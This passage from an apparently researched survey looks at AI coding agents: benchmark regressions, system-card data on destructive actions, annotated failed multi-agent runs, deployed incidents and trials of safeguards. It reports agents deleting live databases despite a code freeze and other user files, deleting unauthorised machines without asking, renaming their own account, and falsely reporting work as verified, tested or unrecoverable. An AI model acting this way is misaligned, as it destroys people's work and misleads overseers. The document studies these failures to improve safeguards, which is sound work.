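| SWE-CI | up to 20 rounds | over 50% of runs free of regressions (two Claude Opus models) |
| SWE-Milestone | 14 milestones per project on average | combined score of 38% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| SWE-Maintain | 3 | 24% of sequences with all three changes working and no earlier test failing (OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Luna) |

Most of the 20 models in SWE-CI completed fewer than 25% of their runs without a regression. Even a low error rate per round can produce this result, because a run is regression-free only if every round is. If the rounds are independent and a run uses all 20 rounds, a 6.7% chance of a regression in each round leaves 25% of runs without one.

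It is less clear whether regressions become more frequent as changes accumulate. The regression rate rose with the number of rounds for 12 of the 20 models, close to an even split. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. This would cause more regressions in later rounds even if the number of earlier changes made no difference.

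On SWE-Milestone, agents' scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when the tasks came in sequence. Agents kept adding features at a steady pace but failed to prevent regressions. Errors also spread to the milestones that depended on the faulty code, until progress stalled. Deng and colleagues found that agents did better over a whole sequence if they explored the code and ran tests systematically.

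These figures probably understate what the best agents can do now. The models tested on the first two benchmarks date from early 2026 or earlier, and Luna is the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

### Undone work, unfinished work and messy code

SWE-Maintain gives the cleanest count of regressions when the agent starts from the developers' code. That code passes all the tests for the earlier changes, so if one fails afterwards, the agent's change broke it. Averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, agents solved about 46% of the later tasks, but only 34% without breaking an earlier test. About a quarter of their solutions therefore undid part of an earlier change, and an evaluator who tested only the new feature would have accepted them. However, the benchmark hides the earlier tests from the agents, and agents that can run such tests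 could catch some of these regressions themselves.

When agents built on their own earlier changes instead, they solved 40% of the later tasks, but only 20% with all the earlier tests passing. Most of this drop comes from subgoals that were never achieved (open conditions, in planning terms) rather than from later changes undoing earlier ones (threats). In 68% of cases, the code already failed an earlier test before the agent started on the new task. When this happened at the second change, the agent had never completed the first. Only about 43% of first attempts succeeded, and agents hardly ever repaired a failure later.

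Pan and colleagues trace an example in a library that reads lists of changes to text files. An agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. Its code dropped the line endings when splitting the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The agent found its earlier code, copied the logic and failed again. It solved this second task when it started from the developers' code instead.

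An agent's code can pass every test and still be hard to understand or extend. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures this on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages, in which the agent has to keep extending its own program. No agent solved every stage of any problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of all stages. Redundant code and complexity built up faster than in a sample of projects maintained by people. Prompts about quality improved the first version but did not stop later versions from getting worse. The models in SWE-CI also wrote more complex code than human developers, although most of them followed formatting conventions more closely.

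But messier code did not measurably hinder the next change in SWE-Maintain. In the 647 cases where the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests, agents completed the next task without regressions 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when they started the same tasks from the developers' code. The changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and each sequence had only three changes. Problems that build up slowly might not appear until much later.

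These results are relevant to prediction 1, that agents undo earlier subgoals more often when the subgoals interact. If all the earlier changes are equally at risk, the regressions on the developers' code correspond to a $q$ (the chance of undoing one subgoal while achieving another) of about 0.18 for each earlier change. That is much higher than the 0.01 in the worked example, and much higher than one would expect from the blocks-world results, where strong models often used a safe order.

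Testing the prediction also requires comparing connected changes with independent ones, and that comparison is still missing. Pan and colleagues classify 145 of their 200 later changes as extending, modifying or depending on earlier behavior, and 55 as independent. Their research questions do not include whether agents broke more tests in the first group, but they have released all the runs, so someone could check. For now, the evidence shows that agents often undo earlier work in real software, but not that they do so because the changes are connected.

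### A failure traced to a missing name

Another case from Pan and colleagues shows how a causal link can fail long after the agent has finished. The project is parse_crontab, a Python library that reads schedules for repeated jobs. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to make it work under Python 3. The old code used a function called xrange, which Python 2 provides and Python 3 does not. The original link was therefore

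$$\text{Python 2} \xrightarrow{\;\text{xrange exists}\;} \text{code that calls xrange}.$$

Moving to Python 3 deletes the condition, so it threatens the link. Reordering cannot help, because the whole point of the task is to run this code after the move. There are two other repairs:

- *Add a new producer.* The developers added a definition of xrange that covers the whole file. In Chapman's terms, this definition is a white knight.
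- *Remove the precondition.* The agent rewrote the calls in the one function that the task used, so that they no longer needed xrange.

Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. Later changes from the project's history then added more calls to xrange. The developers' definition covered the new calls, but the agent's version did not define the name. When the agent later had to make the code accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of the 10 tests failed because xrange was undefined in code unrelated to weekdays.

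This differs from a textbook threat because the step that needed xrange did not exist when the agent made its choice. A planner with a complete list of steps would have found the new calls and linked them to a producer, but nobody has such a list in a software project. The failure also fits prediction 4, that damage often appears long after the action that caused it, since the agent's tests showed no problem for two changes.

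### What the tests leave out

A test can protect a condition only if someone writes it, and often nobody does. Pan and colleagues chose 300 real changes from projects that already had test suites. For 108 of them, more than a third, the developers had either changed no tests or written tests that could not distinguish the new behavior from the old. A later programmer could have undone any of these 108 changes without failing a test submitted with it. Pan and colleagues had to write tests for these changes themselves.

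Tests can also protect behavior that should change. In six of the 100 sequences, the developers' last change deliberately replaced behavior that an earlier test checked. A causal link ends once the step that needs the condition has happened, but a test stays in the suite until someone removes it. When a test fails, an agent may therefore have to work out whether it broke something or the requirement is out of date. Many of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified raise a similar problem because they require details that no user asked for.

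A project's tests also do not check files outside the project or edits that a user is making while the agent works. If an agent overwrites half an hour of a colleague's unfinished work, every test may still pass.

### Deleting files and overwriting a user's edits

OpenAI has tested its coding models for this kind of damage since early 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also instructed Codex to clarify such conflicts with the user.

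OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives four models' scores on this test and on a harder one, in which the agent has to revert its own changes after a long run while leaving the user's work alone. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
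| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at leaving a user's edits alone but worse at separating those edits from its own, so its training seems to have taught only the first skill. Separating the edits requires knowing who made each change, which a planner records as the producer in a causal link. OpenAI later trained its agents on this task too, and GPT-5.5 did much better, although it still achieved a perfect reversion only about half the time.

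The next generation did slightly worse on the first test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an avoidance score of 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so the change in scores reflects the difference in instructions as well as the models.

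Avoiding damage is easier for an agent that gets little done. When a run counted only if the agent both preserved the user's data and completed the task, Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44. About half of the runs that preserved the user's data therefore failed at the task.

OpenAI also simulated how Sol would behave in its employees' coding sessions. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, though such actions remained rare. In one case from internal use, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be lost. GPT-5.6 also mistakenly deleted some customers' home directories, according to a statement by OpenAI's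 Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026).

The trend then reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that flagged Astra for 34 such serious actions and Sol for 73. Astra's reasoning showed more awareness of being tested, but the gap in flags was about as large in tasks where neither model expressed such awareness. In a separate set of deliberately confusing workplace tasks, Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9%, while Astra took none. Sol's rate also fell to zero when it had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, as it does by default for users.

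The change from GPT-5.5 to Sol fits prediction 3, that better planners may still violate unstated conditions. OpenAI suspects that Sol's serious actions were partly caused by its greater persistence, which is useful on long tasks. The change from Sol to Astra shows that the problem need not grow with capability, but it is weaker evidence against prediction 3, because OpenAI specifically trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and penalized unauthorized ones.

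This training, like the hazard instruction in the kitchen test, cannot supply local facts, such as which virtual machine holds a colleague's uncommitted work. To judge the prediction properly, researchers would have to follow one series of models and measure both how often they break tested behavior and how often they damage things that no test or instruction covers.

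## Records of failed runs and deployed incidents

Test scores measure how often agents fail, but not how a failure develops. Learning that requires reading a whole run and tracing the failure back to its first error, as Wang and colleagues did for 95 failed runs in November 2026. Reports of real incidents are less complete, but unlike those runs, they cover damage to systems that people rely on.

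### Tracing each failure to its first fault

The runs come from six systems in which several language model agents work together. All but seven of the runs are from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts to answer difficult questions. In one of its two systems, Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In the other, CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a team of agents with different expert roles.

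The annotator was also a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, following a written protocol of about four pages. The most important field is the *origin*, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude also recorded what kind of fault it was, whether anything in the run contradicted it, whether any agent flagged a problem, and what the agents did next. For each step it named, Claude had to cite a specific place in the log so that readers can check it.

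| Kind of first fault | Runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Fabricated fact, result or check | 25 | 26% |
| Misread or dropped observation | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Tool or interface fault | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an external system | 1 | 1% |

In one form of fabrication, an agent passed the placeholder text "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool as if it were a real key.

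Most faults in the Who&When runs came early, with the median origin 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the origin and the symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps. This gap mostly reflects how early the faults came, because the protocol defines the symptom as the step that delivers the failing answer or, if there is none, the end of the run.

The protocol has no category for subgoals that an agent achieves and then undoes. If an agent destroyed an earlier result that it still needed, Claude would probably have recorded that as a wrong decision, so the 42% may include some such cases. They are probably few, because finding one fact seldom makes another unavailable. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in what the agent believed or planned, such as a list of facts or an assumption about a web page.

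### Evidence that agents ignored

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the fault occurred. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent acted on it. In 41 of these 60 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

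Wang and colleagues describe a similar failure by agents that had to repair a slider in the plotting library Matplotlib that blocked input to other controls. One agent ran a test script that opened a window a person would have had to operate. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, but added that its output was "just an example". The planning agent ignored this caveat, declared the solution tested and ended the task.

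An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded to a problem or a doubt in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. No response removed the faulty state completely, and only four removed part of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so they soon got stuck again.

These numbers make agents look worse at recovering than they are. An agent that corrects its mistake is more likely to succeed, and a collection of failures excludes successful runs. Even within a failed run, the protocol counts only faults that persisted to the end. In 11 runs, human annotators had blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these the earlier step was a real error that the agents later repaired.

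Starting agents in an erroneous state avoids this selection problem. Wang and colleagues cite CUA-Recovery, a benchmark that does this with 2,250 desktop states. Agents recognized the error at most 44% of the time. Failing to notice errors therefore seems to be a real weakness, even if agents recover more often than the 95 runs suggest.

### How far to trust the annotations

Human annotators had marked the "decisive step" in every Who&When run, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude identified the origin of the failure, meaning the earliest fault, without using these labels. Its choice matched the decisive step in 40 of 88 runs and was within one step of it in 52. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. This is consistent with the definitions, since the decisive step need not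 be the earliest fault.

Many of the runs are short, which makes agreement easier. The median CaptainAgent run has nine steps, so a random guess would often land within one step of the human label. On the longer Magentic-One runs, Claude was within one step 45% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude chose a later step than the human annotators did. They have not yet had people check a wider sample, and they think such a check could change some of the fault-type labels.

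In Who&When, 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the orchestrator crashed. This count comes from a text search of the raw logs and does not depend on Claude's judgment. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness printed a final answer after the crash that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures.

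The study also provides almost no evidence about side effects. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, and Claude found no lasting outside harm in the other three. Because every run failed, the results cannot show how often a given kind of fault leads to failure.

### Which controls might have helped

For each run, Claude judged which controls would have detected the fault and been able to act on it, and which one was the most direct:

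| Control | Runs reached (of 95) | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Goal, limits and required evidence fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Rules that block certain actions | 30 | 3 |
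| Software tests or similar checks | 20 | 8 |

These are estimates, since nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The first row largely repeats the finding that most runs contained unused evidence. A judge must also act on the evidence it reads, which the verifier in the gym example did not do.

The rules that block actions are the closest match to prediction 5, the prediction that checking each action against recorded conditions prevents more harm than asking the agent to be careful. These rules could have addressed the fault in about a third of the runs but were rarely the most direct remedy. This makes sense for question answering, where failures usually start with a mistaken belief and few actions change anything, so the result is weak evidence about agents that edit databases.

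Restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated it. The next section covers trials of rollback and monitoring, which test such remedies directly.

### The agent that renamed its own account

The agent that called itself "Alex Turner" comes from a different benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which simulates a software company. The benchmark's paper describes the agent as renaming another user. But Wang and colleagues read the released log, from a run with Amazon's Nova Pro model, and found that the agent had renamed its own administrator account.

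The agent needed Alex Turner to tell it where a code repository was. The log shows this sequence:

1. With its second browser action, the agent opened the page for managing chat users.
2. Seven actions later, it had changed its own name and username to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name.
3. It guessed one web address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and tried two web searches. All four attempts failed.
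4. It opened a private chat with another colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex", followed by its question.
5. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex Turner's reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

The renaming does threaten a condition that the agent's own task needed. To find Alex by name, the agent needs the name to identify one person:

$$\text{start} \xrightarrow{\;\text{one user is named Alex Turner}\;} \text{send Alex the question}$$

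Adding a second Alex Turner breaks this link, but that does not explain the failure, because the agent wrote to Mike Chen, whose account it had not changed. If it had kept its own name and still written to Mike Chen, it would probably have waited just as long.

The agent waited a long time because it believed it had asked Alex, when nobody had. In planning terms, "Alex has received the question" was an open condition, since no step had yet made it true. The chat header displayed the recipient's name, so the agent had the evidence to notice the mistake.

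The new name is a separate problem, because it could mislead any colleague who looks for Alex. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not change the name back. Wang and colleagues propose a rule against editing the directory, which would prevent the side effect. To address the wait, they propose checking the recipient before sending a message and asking for help after a set number of identical replies.

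### Three incidents in deployment

In the following three incidents, an agent destroyed real data during a harmless task:

| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | William Baude, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Help build an app, but change nothing during a freeze | Move a website and clean up duplicates | Renumber pages |
| Action | Deleted a live database | Destroyed a live site's network, services and database | Deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes |
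| Condition violated | Live data stay unchanged | The existing site keeps running | The notes still exist |
| Stated beforehand? | Yes, repeatedly | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Recovered | Yes, by rollback | Yes, with Amazon's help | Yes, through Dropbox |
| Best classification | Ignored instruction | Misread state | Unprotected condition |

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds apps from conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent all changes to live systems. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

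When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked because its database queries returned nothing. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterwards. If it is accurate, it suggests that the agent misread the state of the database as well as ignoring an instruction. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he says in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* that "the rollback did work".

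**DataTalks.Club.** Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* lists his four-step migration plan, which would switch the main domain to the new version only once everything worked. No step in the plan required undoing another.

According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against letting a new site share infrastructure with Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club, but Grigorev did not want to maintain two setups. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss of the platform to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from what was safe to delete. The agent then used Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy an entire setup, and deleted the platform along with its recovery snapshots.

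In this incident, the planner started from a wrong initial state. Deleting duplicates is reasonable, but it does damage if the supposed duplicates are the only live copy. A rule to delete only duplicates would not have helped unless something first checked that they were duplicates.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. Few people would think to tell an agent not to delete a document while renumbering its pages, so this looks like an unprotected condition. This classification is the least certain of the three because Claude blamed "carelessness" in its apology, which does not explain how the deletion happened. Claude may have misread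 which files it was working on.

None of these cases is clearly an undone subgoal, and neither are three others:

- In July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, Google's Gemini CLI misinterpreted one failed command and went on to destroy a user's files.
- In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups with a single call. lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent then listed the safety rules it had broken.
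- In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the user had told it to change only a test copy. It misread a Windows directory junction, a folder entry that leads to a different folder.

The first and third are misread states, and the second appears to be an ignored instruction. The categories can overlap, though, since a misread state can make an agent undo its own work. Suppose a command to create a folder fails and the agent doesn't notice. If it then moves ten files "into" the folder one at a time, some systems will give each file the folder's name and overwrite the previous one. The agent loses nine files because it wrongly believed the folder existed.

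The incidents provide some support for prediction 2, that side effects are more common when an agent's work shares state with other work. SaaStr writes that Replit used a single database for both development and live data, without Lemkin's knowledge. At DataTalks.Club, two websites shared one setup. In both cases, separation would have made it harder for work on one to destroy the other. But these cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often agents work safely with shared systems.

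An agent that can destroy data may also be able to destroy its backups. At DataTalks.Club and in the April 2026 case, the agent destroyed both. Baude got the files back because, as Cross points out, Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

### Why incidents give no rates

Estimating how often agents cause damage requires the total number of runs, including those that cause none. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data-security software, counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker but does not give a rate. The rate would be about 1 in 53,000 if those cases came from ten million runs, or about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks does give a rate for its test conditions, because it reports both the number of flagged actions and the total of 54,218 tasks.

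The count of incidents is uncertain too. A founder may post about losing a database, while someone who loses a few old files may not notice. Companies also have reasons to keep failures private, and people can disagree about whether an agent was responsible. Nolan describes such a dispute at Amazon, where internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone later deleted that reference. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI.

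Even records of well-known cases can contain errors. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls Lemkin's data loss permanent, although he recovered the data. Anyone estimating incident severity from such entries would count a recoverable loss as permanent.

### Whether damage appears late

Prediction 4 was that damage often appears long after the action that caused it. Faults in the 95 runs tended to come early, but the 67% gap is the distance from the fault to the final answer or the end of the run, not to the first visible sign of trouble. In 32 runs, the evidence was visible from the start, so the delay came from agents not using it rather than from damage that produced no signal.

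Other studies that Wang and colleagues cite fit the prediction better. In 1,794 annotated runs by coding agents, the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In another experiment, researchers deliberately introduced tool faults, and agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Faults without an obvious sign are therefore more likely to persist into later steps, as the missing xrange definition did in the crontab library.

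The deployed incidents mostly suggest that people discover damage quickly. Grigorev noticed while the agent was still destroying the site, and several of the other losses took only seconds or minutes. Damage can clearly go unnoticed for longer, but neither the failed runs nor the incidents establish that this is common. Incident reports are especially likely to omit such cases, because a colleague who looks for a missing file three weeks later may never learn that an agent deleted it.

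## Trials of safeguards

Claude could only estimate which safeguards might have helped in the 95 failed runs. Other researchers have tested safeguards by running agents with them in place. Some check a plan before the agent acts, some intervene when it is about to change something, and others try to repair the result afterwards.

### Outside programs that check the plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed pairing a language model with programs that check its plans. Their design, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

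1. The model writes a complete plan.
2. Checkers called critics test the plan. If the task has a PDDL description, one critic can be VAL, the validator used in the formal planning tests. Others can check a budget or a timetable.
3. If all the critics that test correctness accept the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines their objections into one message and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

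If the critics never accept an incorrect plan, the system never returns one. When the model is too weak for a task, the user gets no plan, which is much safer than having an agent carry out a faulty one. The critics can't guarantee that the system finds a plan, because that depends on what the model proposes.

The design doesn't depend on the claim in the paper's title, which is out of date because frontier models now solve about as many competition tasks as a leading planner. In early tests with VAL as the critic, models solved 82% of blocks world problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a package delivery domain. They solved only about 10% in a version of the blocks world with misleading names, because they rarely proposed a plausible plan.

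Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per task:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan a trip with hotels, meals and a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Order a tour of several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
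| Meet friends in different places | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Find a free time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics helped in every case, but they could not compensate for a model that proposed no good plans. On the 200 hardest city tours, GPT-4o went from no correct answers to six. The system also had an unusual advantage because its critics came from the benchmarks' scoring code, whereas an agent working for a real user has no equivalent program to check what the user will accept.

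The extra rounds take time and money, but a checker can also save money by making a cheaper model good enough. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that in some domains, a smaller model in a loop with a checker matched or beat OpenAI's o1, an expensive reasoning model of the time.

Kambhampati and colleagues also mention that models wrote more executable plans when the researchers relaxed a domain so that its actions no longer interfered with each other. This supports prediction 1, about interacting subgoals, but only weakly, because relaxing a domain also removes other ways for a plan to fail.

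### A model that checks its own plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that a simpler safeguard, having the model criticize its own plan, doesn't work. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color. Self-criticism made the results worse, because GPT-4 failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

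Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had much more success. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, wrote a plan, criticized it and revised it up to ten times. For comparison, they also ran the same loop with VAL as the critic:

| Domain | No criticism | Self-criticism | VAL as critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks world, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
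| Blocks world, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Package delivery | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package delivery, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Rooms with locked doors | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

With a majority vote of five separate critiques, the first figure for self-criticism rose to 89.3%, almost as high as with VAL.

The wording of the instructions seems to explain much of this success. The prompt told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they were met, and write down the resulting state. This is the calculation that defines a valid STRIPS plan. When Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one after another, most of the benefit disappeared:

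| Instructions for the critique | Solved at first | Solved after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| No description of the domain | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also no three-step procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also no instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Checking each action against its preconditions raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, while a general request to verify the plan barely helped.

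The model's most common remaining mistake was accepting a flawed plan, and it hardly ever rejected a correct one. A safeguard should err in the other direction, because rejecting a good plan leads to one more attempt, whereas accepting a bad one could destroy a database. The full prompt used about 6 model calls per problem, and the version with five votes used about 14.

Like VAL, self-criticism would approve the plan that deletes the colleague's dataset in the disk-space example, because nothing in the description protects the dataset.

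### Checking preconditions after a failed step

A plan that is valid as written can still fail when the agent carries it out. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, tested a simulated household robot on jobs such as making breakfast, which took people 117 actions on average. GPT-4o wrote a list of subgoals, and 19.5% failed when the robot tried them.

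When a subgoal failed, GPT-4o first decided whether it mattered. If it did, the model used the plan and a list of the objects the robot had seen to look for unmet preconditions. For example, the robot might have to put down a cup before it could pick up a knife. The robot then carried out the extra steps and tried the subgoal again.

GPT-4o judged that 93% of the subgoals reaching this stage had unmet preconditions, but only 14% of the subgoals the stage handled then succeeded. Farag and colleagues examined 30 that still failed after the extra steps:

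| Reason | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The robot could not find the object | 16 |
| The extra steps were right, but the robot could not carry them out | 10 |
| GPT-4o identified the wrong preconditions | 4 |

The model was usually right about what was missing but had no way to supply it. The robot often stood at the wrong angle or distance, which the list of objects did not show. Of the failed subgoals, 41% failed because of a missing object and 32% because of the robot's position. Only about 10% failed because of unmet standard preconditions, such as having a free hand or holding a knife.

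The precondition stage still helped the robot complete more tasks. It completed 36.5% with the full recovery system, 32.0% without the precondition stage and 24.9% with no recovery.

Shakey's monitor did a similar job in 1971, but it could check its computed list of conditions before a step failed, whereas GPT-4o had to guess the list after the failure. Guessing afterward is acceptable if the failed step did nothing, as when a robot cannot pick up a knife, but it is too late if the step destroyed something. The benchmark scored only the conditions in the task's goal, so it does not show whether the extra steps had unintended side effects.

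### Looking for leftover mess

Bachner and Gamliel (2025), in *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, used a language model to look for steps that a robot's stated goal leaves out. In their main example, a robot has to fetch a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on a table. Two classical planners found seven-step plans that left the fridge open, because the goal did not mention the door and no later step needed it closed. Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a step to close it.

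The suggestion can enter the plan in two ways. The language model can rewrite the plan directly, but the published algorithm then adds the rewritten plan to a store of approved plans without having the planner check it again. Alternatively, "fridge closed" can become a *soft goal*, which is optional but earns the planner a small reward. The planner then adds the step itself, so the finished plan is still valid according to the planner's model.

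A soft goal of this kind works much like Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint, except that the language model supplies it from general knowledge, so nobody has to write it in advance. General knowledge includes closing fridge doors, but not the fact that a particular family leaves its shed unlocked for a neighbor. The evidence consists of worked examples, so it is unknown how often such a review would miss a mess or tidy up something that people wanted left alone.

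### Labels that describe a tool's effects

The harness can inspect each tool call before it goes through, but doing this well requires information about what the call will change. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, destructive or *idempotent* (repeating a call has no further effect). Under the specification, these labels are hints, and software should not base security decisions on them.

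According to Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, a census of 98,291 registered tools found that many carried such labels, but that the labels were too coarse to show what a call does. Their own test environment, EffectWorld, has a more detailed system with four kinds of effect, each with a rule for the agent:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
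| Pure: only calculates | Find the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read: looks at data | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a correctable change | Move a calendar event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive: cannot be taken back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

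Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it, even though nothing has disappeared from the mailbox.

Each tool also has a *footprint*, a list of the data it reads and writes. For instance, a tool that moves event 12 reads and writes event 12. The footprint is a coarse version of a STRIPS action's add and delete lists. It is enough to detect a possible threat to any recorded condition that involves event 12, though it doesn't specify what the event will look like afterwards. If the event's number is not yet known, the footprint covers all events.

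### Training agents to use the labels

Kovalenko and Redchych trained models of at most 4 billion parameters on correct runs with EffectWorld's office tools. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 53% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. The first trained version completed 99% and made no such calls.

The good habits did not transfer well to an online shop whose tools the models had never seen. There, standard training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds became more common:

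| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 74% | 7 |
| Standard training | 83% | 24 |
| Training with effect labels in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| Training with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |

The models seem to have learned to ask before using particular office tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. Showing them the labels reduced violations slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers trained another version to prefer good actions to bad ones. It made only five unconfirmed calls but completed just 67% of the shop tasks.

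Larger models may generalize better, so these results are weak evidence about frontier agents. But they do show a limit of relying on the model to ask for confirmation. The scoring program could identify every unconfirmed call from the labels alone, so a harness with the same labels could have held each one until the user confirmed it, whether or not the model had learned to ask.

### Permissions, confirmation and review

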